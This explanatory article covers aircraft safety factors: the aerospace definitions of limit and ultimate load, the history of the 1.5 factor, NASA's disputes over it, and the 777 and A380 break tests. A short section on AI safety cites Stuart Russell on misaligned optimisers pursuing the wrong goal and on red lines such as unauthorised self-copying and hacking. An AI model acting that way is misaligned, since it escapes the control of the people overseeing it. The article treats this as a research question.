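# Safety factors and design margins: when spare capacity measures safety

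## What a safety factor is, and why it bears on measuring safety

Engineers decide how strong a structure must be by multiplying the largest load they expect it to meet by a number called the factor of safety. For most airliner structure, the factor is 1.5. If the largest load expected on a wing fitting in service is 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes, the fitting must hold 150 kN without breaking. Safety requirements for bridges, buildings, cranes, pressure vessels and spacecraft also take the form of spare capacity, but the factor varies considerably by field. About 2 is common for the members of a building frame, and 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels.

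Some artificial intelligence researchers hold that a system's safety can't be inferred from its capability and so needs its own measure. Structures seem to be a counterexample, because a beam that can carry more is safer, other things equal. How good a counterexample this is depends on what the measures of capacity and safety include.

### Limit load, ultimate load and margin

A load is a force on a structure, such as the weight of cargo or the pressure of air on a wing. Strength is the largest load the structure can carry before it fails in some stated way. A metal part can usually fail in two ways. Under a modest load it bends a little and springs back when the load is removed. Past a certain load it yields, meaning it stays partly bent. It may then carry considerably more load before it breaks. The part therefore has one strength against yielding and another against breaking, and engineers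 check both. In brittle materials the two strengths are so close that checking against breaking is usually enough.

American aircraft designers of the 1930s used "design load", "expected load" and "applied load" loosely, and the US Army Air Corps standardized a set of terms that aerospace engineers still use. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), written for NASA, defines them. Limit load is the largest load expected on the structure. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by the factor of safety against breaking. Yield load is limit load multiplied by a separate factor against yielding. These are all requirements that a designer can write down before any part exists.

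The calculation represents the part's strength as an "allowable" load, the highest load that will not make the material fail (or, for yielding, leave it permanently deformed). In Raju and colleagues' diagram, the allowable load is below the material's average strength, with a deduction for notches and the like, so the strength figure used in the calculation is already cautious.

Two formulas connect these quantities:

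factor of safety = ultimate load ÷ limit load

margin of safety = (strength ÷ ultimate load) − 1

A part with a limit load of 100 kN and a required factor of 1.5 has an ultimate load of 100 × 1.5 = 150 kN. If its actual strength is 165 kN, its margin of safety is 165 ÷ 150 − 1 = 0.10, so it is 10 per cent stronger than required. With a strength of 150 kN, the margin would be zero and the part would still pass. With 140 kN, the margin would be about −0.07 and the part would fail, even though it could carry the limit load, the worst load expected in service, with 40 per cent to spare.

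The margin for yielding is calculated the same way. Suppose the part starts to bend permanently at 120 kN, and the rule requires only that it not do so at the limit load of 100 kN (a yield factor of 1.0). The yield margin is then 120 ÷ 100 − 1 = 0.20. A part can pass one check and fail the other, so a margin quoted without its failure mode is incomplete.

Many engineering textbooks, and many fields outside aerospace, don't use a separate design load. They define the factor of safety as strength divided by expected load, and the margin as that factor minus one. These definitions give quite different values for the 165 kN part.

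| | Aerospace usage | Common textbook usage |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of safety | 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 (required) | 165 ÷ 100 = 1.65 (achieved) |
| Margin of safety | 165 ÷ 150 − 1 = 0.10 | 1.65 − 1 = 0.65 |
| Meaning of zero margin | Strength equals ultimate load | Strength equals limit load |

A part with zero margin in the textbook sense is about to break under its highest expected load, while a part with zero margin in the aerospace sense is 50% stronger than that load requires. The aerospace convention also separates the surplus strength required by the rule from the surplus the designer is free to use, which the textbook ratio combines. The part's strength exceeds its limit load by 65 kN. The rule requires 50 kN of that surplus, so a designer who needs to save weight may remove metal only until the other 15 kN are gone.

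Going further requires a formal exception, which NASA calls a waiver. Raju and colleagues audited four NASA projects, including the Space Shuttle orbiter and its external fuel tank, and found that the vast majority met NASA's standard factor of 1.4. Projects that had obtained a waiver or relaxed the requirement had given a technical justification, which the auditors judged "necessary, but not sufficient". They recommended treating a waiver for reusable or recurring hardware as a one-time exception, never as a precedent.

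### What the factor covers

The aviation safety factor of 1.5 goes back to experience with the aluminium aircraft of the early 1930s, and Raju and colleagues say that engineers set such factors by judgment and experience. They list many considerations, including whether the load is steady or repeated, how much workmanship and material vary, how far the method of analysis simplifies the real structure, whether a failure would be catastrophic, whether anything else would carry the load if the part failed, how much testing the part will get, and whether people will be on board.

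They also list what the factor does not cover: uncertainty about the external loads, major variation in the material (from flaws or bad process control, for instance), and "poor/limited understanding of failure modes". This is narrower than the phrase "factor of safety" suggests, and it seems slightly at odds with their opening explanation that engineers add the factor to account for "uncertainties and unknowns". The two statements are consistent if the factor allows for deviations from a broadly correct analysis, such as a stress calculation that is somewhat off or a batch of metal slightly below standard, but not for an analysis that is fundamentally wrong.

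Some errors in the worked example show the difference. Suppose the true largest load is 120 kN, not the 100 kN the designers assumed. The ultimate load should then have been 180 kN, and the margin drops from 0.10 to 165 ÷ 180 − 1, or about −0.08. Or suppose the metal is ten per cent weaker than the records state. The part's strength is then 148.5 kN and the margin is −0.01. In both cases the part no longer meets its requirement but would still survive its largest load, because the mandatory 50 per cent absorbs the error. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since a load of 170 kN would break the part. Now suppose the part will fail by cracking after many thousands of loads far below 100 kN. The 165 kN came from a single steady pull, so no ratio based on it can be used to predict when the crack will grow.

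Mistakes about strength do get into flight hardware, and one of them led to the NASA audit. Tensile tests showed that metal from a scrapped attachment ring, of the kind that joined the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters to its external tank, was weaker than the design required. The board that investigated the loss of the orbiter Columbia said NASA should reinstate a safety factor of 1.4 for the rings. Age can also leave hardware weaker than its design requires, so Raju and colleagues wanted projects to recalculate factors and margins periodically over the life of a programme.

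A factor of safety is a poor way to compare the safety of different kinds of structure. A pressure vessel may have a factor of 4 and a wing 1.5, but that doesn't make the vessel more than twice as safe. Aircraft builders keep the factor low because weight is expensive, and they make up for it with strict quality control and maintenance. Conversely, Raju and colleagues asked NASA to study whether hardware that won't be tested needs a higher factor. A large factor may just compensate for engineers knowing less about the structure.

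### Why some AI researchers want a separate measure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued for treating safety and capability separately in an essay for Edge: "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers mostly build systems that maximise the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that somebody outside the system supplies. A better maximiser gets more of whatever the score rewards, whether or not the score is the right one. The standard example is a machine told to make paper clips, which invents incredible technologies as it converts all the matter it can reach into paper clips. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell called this mismatch between the score and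 what people want the most convincing argument for worry about human-level AI.

On this view, a capability test does not show whether a system is safe. A higher score might even mean greater risk, since Russell adds in the essay that nobody yet understands how much the risk from small errors in a machine's values grows as its decision-making improves. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, so a developer can present gains in capability as progress in safety. A separate measure of safety would not change with capability alone.

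In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides, Russell argues that solving the problem of control belongs inside AI research rather than in a separate field, "just as containment is a part of fusion research". He makes the same comparison in a statement on a page of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and calls for the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it treats AI systems as things that arrive from elsewhere, like an alien spaceship, for somebody else to tame. He argued that AI should become much more like aviation and nuclear power, with systems that are safe by construction.

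A quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed, according to USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, slides on lessons for computing. Safety is now "part of Civil Engineering DNA", and bridge builders learn from failures, add redundancy, and keep a margin of three to six times the calculated load. The slides raise the question of what the equivalent margin in computing would be.

The question arises naturally for anyone who thinks of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to reduce harm from engineered systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this view the Engineering Conception and attributes versions of it to several authors, though some of them claim only that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. The paper objects that the view leaves out projects that a broader conception of AI safety would include.

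A team that organises its work as Russell argues, designing for safety from the first day, still needs a test of whether it has succeeded that is separate from how well the product performs. In a parable from Russell's talk, the aviation industry breeds ever larger birds instead of building machines. The birds grow big enough to carry passengers, but the regulator refuses to certify them because in all the tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. A bird that could lift one and a half times its rated load would have a safety factor of 1.5 against overloading, but that margin would not make it any less likely to eat the passengers.

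### Two readings of the structural case

A beam's capability is the load it can carry. Taken at face value, the safety factor treats the beam's safety against overload as the capability left over after it carries the expected load. To find out whether the beam is safe, a laboratory loads it until it breaks and records the force, so the same instrument and unit measure both capability and safety. If the expected load stays fixed, a stronger beam is less likely to be overloaded. On this reading, the view that safety always needs its own measure would be false as a general claim, though it might still hold for AI.

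On the other reading, strength was never the relevant capability. Airlines buy aircraft for payload and range, not for the force at which a wing breaks. Extra strength usually means extra metal, which the aircraft has to carry on every flight. When an aircraft is already at its maximum take-off weight, each added kilogram of structure displaces a kilogram of passengers, cargo or fuel. An aircraft with a safety factor of 5 would probably be too heavy to take off. The history of NASA's own standard fits this reading, since engineers would be unlikely to work at reducing the required strength if they counted it as performance. Raju and colleagues trace the factor of 1.4 partly to better aluminium alloys and partly to demands for "optimized performance", and they hoped that probabilistic methods might lower the requirement further while keeping the same reliability.

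If a designer has to give up performance to gain strength, then safety depends on how strength compares with load, and measuring the part alone cannot establish it. The same 165 kN part has a margin of 0.10 where the limit load is 100 kN and −0.08 where it is 120 kN. Russell described a similar dependence to Quanta Magazine when discussing proofs about air traffic control software. The prover writes down a conservative envelope for how aeroplanes can accelerate, and the theorem that they will not collide holds in the real world as long as real aeroplanes stay inside that envelope. A limit load is an envelope of this kind. In the 2024 talk, Russell also said that "safe" is too general and too dependent on context to define. He proposed that developers instead prove that their systems will not cross stated red lines, which play roughly the same role for software as a named failure mode does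 for a beam. His examples included systems copying themselves without permission and breaking into other computers.

A crane makes it harder to choose between the readings, because lifting is what a crane is for. Suppose the 165 kN part is a crane's hook, rated for 100 kN. Under the same factor of 1.5, the owner could rate it for 165 ÷ 1.5 = 110 kN. The crane would gain ten per cent in useful capability and the margin of safety would fall to zero, without any change to the steel. These numbers fit both readings. A defender of the first can argue that safety and performance must have been the same thing all along, since a new rating was enough to turn one into the other. A defender of the second can reply that the surplus 15 kN counted as safety only while the owner refrained from using it, which is a fact about how people run the crane.

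They lead to different approaches when applied to AI. Under the first, one would find some capability of which more is always safer, perhaps resistance to manipulated inputs, and measure the surplus. Under the second, one would first state the demand and seek some assurance that it stays fixed as the capacity grows. Structural engineers mostly have that assurance, because although a heavier beam adds to the load it must carry, they can calculate by how much. When a capable optimiser pursues a slightly wrong goal, its own capability creates the demand on any safeguard, so the demand may grow as fast as the capability.

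## The 1.5 rule in aviation: where it came from and what it requires

The airworthiness rules of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, set both the load an airliner must meet and the strength it must have beyond that load. Rule 25.301 covers limit and ultimate loads, and rule 25.303 sets the factor of safety between them at 1.5. Under rule 25.305, the structure may bend at loads up to the limit load, but not so far as to interfere with safe operation, and it must spring back without "detrimental permanent deformation". It must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, but the aircraft need not be fit to fly afterwards.

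Much of the surrounding text covers how to calculate the load. Manufacturers must balance the external forces against the inertia of each item of mass in the aircraft, and distribute those forces over the airframe in a way that closely matches reality or errs on the side of caution. They must check their methods against flight measurements unless they can show that the methods are reliable. If the structure bends enough to shift load from one part to another, the calculation must include the shift. If a failure in the flight controls could shake the aircraft, the manufacturer must also treat that shaking as a limit load, unless it can show that the failure is extremely improbable. The factor itself takes up one sentence and applies only to external loads.

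### From Wilbur Wright's estimate to an implied factor of two

In September 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to sustain "about five times my weight" and testing every piece. He saw no chance of it breaking in the air. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, quotes the letter as an early sign of concern with structural safety.

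Wright's five was the ratio of strength to a weight, whereas a modern factor of safety is the ratio of strength to the largest load the machine is expected to meet. Aircraft designers also express loads relative to weight. The load factor is the force on the wings divided by the weight of the aircraft, so in steady level flight it is 1, or 1g. When a pilot pulls out of a dive, the wings must turn the flight path upwards as well as support the weight, and the load factor can rise to several g. Strength stated as a multiple of weight therefore combines how far the load will exceed the weight with how far the strength will exceed the load.

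Most designers left the two combined for the next thirty years. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, found a proposal to split them as early as 1911, when P. James in France suggested a probable load and a separate safety factor of 1.8 to 2.0. A year later, H. Reissner in Germany proposed a factor of 3 against breaking. The German military rules of 1916 still gave only the combined figure. In a pull-out from a dive, the wings had to carry between 3.5 and 5 times the aircraft's weight, and these figures already included a safety factor of about 2.

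American practice in the 1920s was similar. A typical civil aircraft had to withstand about 6g, and nobody told the pilot to stay below 3g. A. S. Niles, whose design manual the Army used, put the lowest factor of safety for aeroplanes at 2.0, measured against the "maximum probable load". Muller and Schmid describe this figure as more of an opinion than a finding. They think Niles was comparing the design load with the manoeuvres pilots usually flew, not with the hardest ones the aircraft could perform.

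### Pilots catch up with the design loads

For slow aircraft the opinion was fairly harmless. A wing's lift at a given angle to the air grows with the square of the speed. At its stalling speed an aeroplane can just support its own weight, so a sharp pull-up can produce up to 4g at twice that speed and up to 9g at three times that speed. The pilot of an aircraft with a small range of speeds therefore can't load its wings very heavily. As better engines widened that range, the maximum possible load rose.

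Instruments that recorded acceleration in flight made it possible to measure the loads that maneuvers put on an aircraft. From such measurements, Norton and Allen (1921), in *Accelerations in Flight*, judged a load factor of 4.5 sufficient for stunt flying in a JN-4H biplane. In 1924, the Army pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8g in a Fokker PW-7 fighter during a sharp pull-up at 162.5 miles per hour. His flights were the basis of a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later published in a paper also titled *Accelerations in Flight*. The PW-7's design load factor, at which the structure might break, was 8.5, so the factor of safety in that pull-up was 8.5 ÷ 7.8, or about 1.09.

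The Army responded by raising the design load factor of its pursuit aircraft (fighters) to 12. Ebner notes that this gave a factor of about 1.5 over the roughly 8g recorded in the tests. By 1930 a PW-9 pursuit aircraft had reached 9g and a Navy F6C-4 about 10g. Both had design load factors of 12, so the achieved factors had fallen to 1.33 and 1.2.

Stronger aircraft were probably not the main cause of the higher loads, although the pattern looks like demand rising to meet capacity. A faster aeroplane can undergo higher loads even if its structure is no stronger, and the highest figures came from test flights in which pilots deliberately sought high loads. But a stronger structure lets a pilot attempt a harder pull-up and survive it, so load and strength can't be separated entirely. The designers' idea of the largest load went out of date twice within a decade, while the 2.0 in the manual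 remained the same.

Air Corps engineers calculated that covering the highest accelerations on record would take a design load factor of 15.75. They rejected a second increase in strength because of the extra weight and loss of performance, and chose instead to restrict how pilots flew.

### Two conclusions from one set of flights

*The Pressure Distribution over the Wings and Tail Surfaces* (Rhode, 1930) reports the most thorough measurements of aircraft loads up to that time. At the request of the Air Corps, Rhode recorded the air pressure on a PW-9 during pull-ups, rolls, dives and inverted flight. The loads on the tail were about two-thirds of the loads it was designed for.

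Rhode measured loads in flight that reached two-thirds of the design load. He assumed a factor of 2.0, under which no load in flight should exceed half the design load, so he concluded that the design loads should be higher. Air Corps engineers then reviewed the same measurements assuming a factor of 1.5. Under that factor, loads in flight should reach two-thirds of the design load, as Rhode had measured, so the existing requirements seemed about right.

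Suppose the tail's design load was 30 kN and the largest load in flight was 20 kN. With a required factor of 2.0, the tail should hold 40 kN and is too weak. With a required factor of 1.5, it should hold 30 kN and is just strong enough. The 20 kN came from the flights and the 30 kN from the drawings, but the required factor had to come from somewhere else. Muller and Schmid point out that the confusion could have been worse. Under a factor of 2.0, a 12g aircraft should never have been allowed to exceed 6g, and someone who started from the highest recorded acceleration of 9g could have argued for a factor of 1.33.

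Opinion moved towards 1.5 because aircraft kept coming back undamaged. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification, recalled that pilots were flying to two-thirds of the ultimate load factor and beyond without damaging the structure. This is reasonable evidence that the aircraft were strong enough for the flights they had made, but weaker evidence that they could withstand a rarer gust or that a badly made copy of the same aircraft would be strong enough.

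F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, preferred 1.5 because it kept the permitted loads high. An aircraft that breaks at 12g may fly to 6g under a factor of 2.0 and to 8g under a factor of 1.5. At first, the lower factor brought the official limit closer to what pilots were already doing, without making aircraft any weaker.

### The requirement of March 1934

The Air Corps first used a factor of 1.5 in 1930, for tails only. Designers calculated the tail load needed to balance the aircraft in steady flight without power, at every angle of the wing to the air. They then corrected this load for speed and added 50 per cent. The Air Corps made the factor a general requirement in March 1934, when it revised its handbook for aircraft designers. The civil authorities adopted the same factor that year.

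It came with the V-G diagram, a graph of speed against load factor that engineers generally credit to Rhode. A curve on the left marks the greatest lift the wing can produce at each speed, a line along the top the highest permitted load factor, and a line on the right the highest permitted speed. Pilots had to stay inside this boundary, where the aircraft should suffer no significant permanent bending. Epstein thought this principle mattered more than any connection between 1.5 and the properties of a metal.

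Before the diagram, the limit load had only been a forecast of how pilots would fly. The diagram made it partly an instruction to them, which ended the chase between pilots and designers, at least on paper. But a pilot who wants to keep to a schedule has little influence over the size of a gust, so in 1930 the German rules added a separate loading case for a vertical gust of ten metres per second, upwards or downwards.

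Other countries took longer to settle on a factor. Britain required 2.0 until at least 1936, and Montagnon (1944) was still arguing for the American figure in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*. Montagnon also proposed redrawing the flight envelope to agree better with recorded flights, so the factor and the load it multiplied would both change.

### Comparing the American and German rules

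German designers worked to a factor of 1.8 from 1936 to 1945. To judge by the factors alone, a German transport should have been a fifth stronger than an American one. Ebner compared the loads as well. For heavy aircraft, the American civil rules set a limit load factor of 2.5, while the German limit fell towards 2.0 as the weight increased. Multiplying each by its factor of safety gives the strength the designer had to provide:

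American rules: 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75

German rules: 1.8 × 2.0 = 3.6

The American aircraft had to be about 4 per cent stronger for its weight, despite the lower factor. For light aircraft of about two tonnes, the difference was roughly 25 per cent. The German rules also allowed an aircraft to fall up to 10 per cent short because of manufacturing tolerances, so the real factor could be as low as 1.62.

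Which aircraft was safer depends on the loads each one met. If the same gust put 3g on both, the American structure would be at 80 per cent of its required strength and the German one at 83 per cent. If every pilot stayed within their own country's load limit, the German aircraft would have had more strength in reserve. Ebner called both the load factors and the ultimate load factors empirical quantities with "hardly any physical significance".

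### Did aluminium set the number?

A popular explanation bases the 1.5 factor on the properties of the metal. If an alloy breaks at 1.5 times the stress at which it begins to bend permanently, then a part that just holds ultimate load will also just avoid permanent bending at limit load, so no strength is wasted. In Raju and colleagues' version, engineers had evidence by 1932 that the parts of successful aircraft did not bend permanently in service. The common structural material was an aluminium alloy called 17ST, whose breaking strength was 1.5 times its yield strength, and so the "arbitrary 1.5 safety factor" won universal acceptance.

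Two other engineers from the US space programme, Modlin and Zipay (2014), disagreed in a briefing titled *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*. They wrote that the NASA white paper contained "some errors and misinterpretations" and listed the aluminium story among common misconceptions. They reproduced strength figures from a government handbook of October 1940, some of which are below, in pounds per square inch.

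| Material | Breaking strength | Yield strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
| 17SRT aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 42,000 | 1.31 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
| 24SRT aluminium sheet | 65,000 | 50,000 | 1.30 |
| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| X-4130 steel, thin | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
| Spruce, in bending | 9,400 | 6,200 | 1.52 |
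| Spruce, in compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |

The figures are strong evidence against the version with 17ST. That alloy's ratio of breaking strength to yield strength was 1.72, and Epstein used the same two strengths to argue that the factor would have been about 1.7 if it had been based on the alloy. A part made of 17ST that just broke at 150 kN would begin to bend permanently at about 87 kN, well below a limit load of 100 kN. The ratio for the newer alloy 24ST is much closer to 1.5, but the Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tails before it began to use 24ST.

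Modlin and Zipay overstate the case, however, when they write that other airframe materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5. Their own table has 1.53 for a steel in wide use through the 1920s and 1.52 for spruce in bending. Ebner put yield at 60 to 70 per cent of breaking strength for materials up to the end of the 1920s, which gives ratios between 1.43 and 1.67. These ratios were close enough to 1.5 to make it a comfortable choice of safety factor. Shanley gave two reasons not to read more into the similarity. Parts in compression often fail by buckling, to which the ratio does not apply, and parts in tension nearly always fail at their joints, which are weaker than the plain metal. Muller and Schmid conclude that the material properties supported the choice but did not cause it, and the recollections of Epstein and Shanley bear this out.

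In 1939, the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the factor because the latest alloys yielded closer to their breaking strength. That change would have been justified if the factor had been based on the properties of older aluminium. The branch kept the factor at 1.5 after hearing that it was tied to "the many uncertainties in airplane design", among them fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variation in the thickness of the metal. It might also help an aircraft survive shellfire.

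### The dispute over what 1.5 covers

NASA's engineers also disagree about which uncertainties the factor is meant to cover. Raju and colleagues include imperfect analysis but not uncertain external loads. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, hold nearly the opposite view. They say the factor covers inadvertent loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads produce, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. It does not cover errors of analysis, poor design, variation in material properties or manufacturing mistakes. They call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if the spare strength saves an aircraft with misdrilled holes.

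One of their arguments is that the factor is older than computer modelling, so none of it can allow for modelling errors. This is not very persuasive, since engineers with slide rules made errors too. The Air Corps engineers who reanalysed the PW-9 flights described the 50 per cent as an allowance for imperfect materials, "approximations of analysis and general lack of knowledge of loads". Ebner's list is just as broad and adds wear and corrosion. Both NASA accounts therefore seem too narrow as history.

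The narrower reading has more to recommend it as a working practice. Zipay and colleagues point out that the cautious strength figures in handbooks already allow for variation in materials. A part also has only one surplus, so a loads engineer and a stress analyst cannot both count on the full 50 per cent to cover their own errors. A part designed to hold 150 kN against a limit load of 100 kN can survive either a real load of 120 kN or an error of analysis that leaves it with only 120 kN of strength. If both happen at once, the load equals the strength, and nothing is left to cover a weak batch of metal.

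Members of the two camps have also written together. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju advise analysts to keep some margin of safety on top of the required factor, to allow for variation between parts and the limitations of the analysis. Engineers can also allow separately for uncertain loads. Early in a spacecraft project, they commonly multiply the calculated loads by at least 1.5, then reduce that multiplier as their models improve. With a factor of safety of 1.4 on top, the first design may have to carry 2.1 times the calculated load. Larsen and Raju object that the extra multiplier is arbitrary and adds mass that engineers may never be able to remove.

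Accidents show that airliners do exceed their limit loads, though rarely. A Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in 1966 after a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit". In 1979 a Boeing 727 lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and still landed, with serious structural damage. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the people on board felt up to 5g before the captain recovered control. Zipay and colleagues use such cases to illustrate the purpose of the 1.5 factor, but the factor alone can't explain how the 747SP survived. With a limit of 2.5g, the required strength is only 3.75g. The aircraft had probably burned enough fuel to be well below its maximum weight, so each g put less force on the wings, and it may have been stronger than the rules required.

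Muller and Schmid conclude that the factor is rational, because it reflects the ratio between design loads and flown loads in the 1920s and 1930s, but also arbitrary, because nobody can say exactly which variations it protects against or how much safety it provides. A NATO research group's collection of papers, *Factors of Safety* (1977), referred to the "lack of a rational basis" for the factors in use.

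### What the margin costs in weight

Those who want a lower factor usually want a lighter aircraft. Zipay and colleagues estimate the saving with a formula from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight varies with the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604:

new weight ÷ old weight = (new factor ÷ 1.5)^0.604

Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 per cent of the weight. Muller and Schmid put the saving at 10.5 per cent for a factor of 1.25, which the US military has used for missiles. Strength falls faster than weight because much of an airframe's weight does not depend on the factor. In one fighter they describe, the wing structure weighed about 1,800 pounds, but the skins that provide most of the bending strength weighed only 735. Flaps, actuators and seals would weigh nearly the same under any factor.

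Zipay and colleagues think a 4 per cent saving in structural weight does not justify lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4. In their simple model, where loads follow a bell curve and limit load lies three standard deviations from the mean, the change makes a breaking load about four times as likely. They would rather tighten manufacturing tolerances, select better batches of metal, or look for unnecessary caution in the loads. An airline might value the saving more, because on an airliner with 30 tonnes of structure it amounts to 1.2 tonnes, or about a dozen passengers with their luggage. *Flight Load Factors (1941)*, a US government paper for pilots, similarly says that the share of an aircraft's weight that depends on design loads is smaller than one might suppose, but represents considerable payload on a large aeroplane.

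Lowering a safety factor may require other changes, as the history of NASA's standard factor of 1.4 shows. According to Muller and Schmid, an Air Force laboratory chose 1.4 only for the booster of the X-20 spaceplane and paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. The laboratory did not intend the 1.4 to be used more widely or without the 1.1. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of only 1.0. They compensated partly by controlling the load: they updated steering programs on the day of launch and restricted how a spacecraft could fly during re-entry.

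### Why 1.5 does not always mean 50 per cent more load

Muller and Schmid call it an "erroneous idea" that a factor of 1.5 always leaves an aircraft able to fly 50 per cent beyond its limit. Designers normally take the forces at limit load and multiply each by 1.5. In a real manoeuvre that is 50 per cent more severe, air flows over the aircraft differently, and some parts receive more than 1.5 times their limit load while others receive less. Suppose the load on a tail fitting rises steadily with the severity of the manoeuvre, reaching 70 per cent above its limit load when the manoeuvre is 50 per cent over the limit. A fitting with exactly the required strength will break when the manoeuvre is only about 36 per cent over the limit.

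The stress in a structure may not rise in proportion to the load either. A biplane's bracing wires compressed its wing spars lengthwise while the air bent them upwards, and the more a spar bowed, the more the compression added to the bending. Suppose the compression at limit load is half of what would make the spar buckle. By the usual approximation, this doubles the bending that the air load alone would cause. At 1.5 times the load, the compression reaches three-quarters of the buckling value and quadruples the bending from the air load, which is itself 1.5 times as large. The bending stress is then three times what it was at limit load. An engineer who checked only that the metal could bear 1.5 times the bending stress at limit load would think the spar could carry 50 per cent more load, but it would fail at 20 per cent more.

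This is why it matters that rule 25.303 applies the factor to external loads and not to stresses. The engineer has to start from the full ultimate load and work out its effect on the structure, including bowing. Larsen and Raju point out that margins calculated on load and on stress differ wherever the two do not rise in proportion, as in a panel that has begun to buckle. The Air Corps drew its first V-G diagram at ultimate load in 1934 because of this problem in biplanes. It moved the diagram to limit load in 1936, as monoplanes were taking over.

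Even where everything is proportional, pilots can't use the extra 50 per cent the way they use the load below the limit. Beyond limit load the structure may bend permanently, and an aircraft that may have bent needs inspection, and perhaps repair, before it flies again. A calculation is also not always enough to establish that the extra 50 per cent is there. Under rule 25.307, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable, and the Federal Aviation Administration can require a test to ultimate load where a test to limit load might not be enough.

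## Loading airliners until they break: the 777, A380, 787 and 777X tests

The most direct way to find out whether an airliner has its extra 50 per cent is to build one that will never fly and load it until it reaches ultimate load or breaks. Engineers call this a full-scale static test because they apply the load slowly and then hold it steady. Of four widely reported tests since 1995, on the Boeing 777, 787 and 777X and the Airbus A380, two ended in a break slightly below ultimate load. A second test seemed unlikely in both cases. Breaking the aircraft is only part of the test's purpose, so this is less lenient than it looks.

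### How a static test works

Engineers fix the airframe in a rig, where hydraulic jacks or weighted cables load it at many points at once to imitate the forces of a particular manoeuvre or gust. In the 777X test, weighted pulleys bent the wings upwards while other forces bent the nose and tail downwards, as happens in a hard pull-up, according to *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a November 2019 Seattle Times article on AviationPros. The test simulated 3.75g, whereas people on a normal flight feel at most about 1.3g.

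Gauges all over the structure measure strain, which is how much a material stretches or shortens relative to its length. Engineers have already predicted these strains with a finite element model, a computer model that divides the structure into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. They raise the load in steps and compare the readings with the predictions. If a gauge at 60 per cent of limit load reads a fifth higher than predicted, that part is probably carrying more load than the engineers calculated, and they can stop the test before it breaks. Boeing (2010) collected thousands of data points a second during a 787 test that lasted more than two hours, and monitored the most important ones live.

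The tests start with the limit load, at which the aircraft must still work. To check this in one A380 test, Airbus held the load for about 45 minutes while engineers operated the spoilers and ailerons, the hinged panels on the wings, according to the trade news site FlightGlobal. At ultimate load, the structure only has to hold for three seconds.

The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014) notes that ultimate-load tests often leave an airframe significantly and permanently bent. One airframe can therefore undergo only a few of these tests, so engineers have to choose which loads to apply. They may combine several load cases in one test, each the worst for a different section of the aircraft.

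### The 777 and A380 wings

Boeing's static tests of the 777 in 1995 showed that the structure could hold ultimate load, according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*. Boeing then kept loading the aircraft until its aluminium wings snapped, at 1.54 times limit load according to the Seattle Times article. The margin of safety was 1.54 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or about 0.03.

A much higher figure would have been a disappointment. If the wings had broken at 1.8 times limit load, and the rest of the structure had the same surplus, the structure would be about 12 per cent heavier than one that broke at exactly 1.5, by the formula that Zipay and colleagues use for older aluminium aeroplanes. An airliner that needs 30 tonnes of structure would then carry an extra 3.5 tonnes on every flight. The estimate is rough, but it shows why designers try to come close to the requirement. A manufacturer can sometimes use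 a surplus later for a heavier version of the aircraft.

Airbus aimed closer still with the A380. The wings of the test airframe failed in Toulouse on Tuesday 14 February 2006, a date inferred from AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that both wings cracked at the same time, between the inboard and outboard engines. The wings had bent upwards by 7.4 metres.

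Accounts of the load at which the A380 wing broke differ slightly. In FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, put it between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load and "within 3%" of the target. A later FlightGlobal report, *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*, gives 1.45, which is 3.3 per cent short of the target; its headline gives the wrong month for the test. *Understanding the 787 structural reinforcement* (Ostrower, 2009) gives 1.47, which may come from subtracting three percentage points from 150 per cent of limit load.

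Garcia said the model had already shown "no margin at ultimate load", because Airbus had removed weight until no margin was left. If a model's errors are as often too high as too low, a wing designed this way has about an even chance of failing its test. Garcia took the near miss as proof of the model's accuracy. An error of about 3 per cent is small for such a complicated structure, but the model had overestimated the wing's strength. The test also checked the predicted strength only where the wing broke. The model's error may have been larger elsewhere, where the wing had metal to spare.

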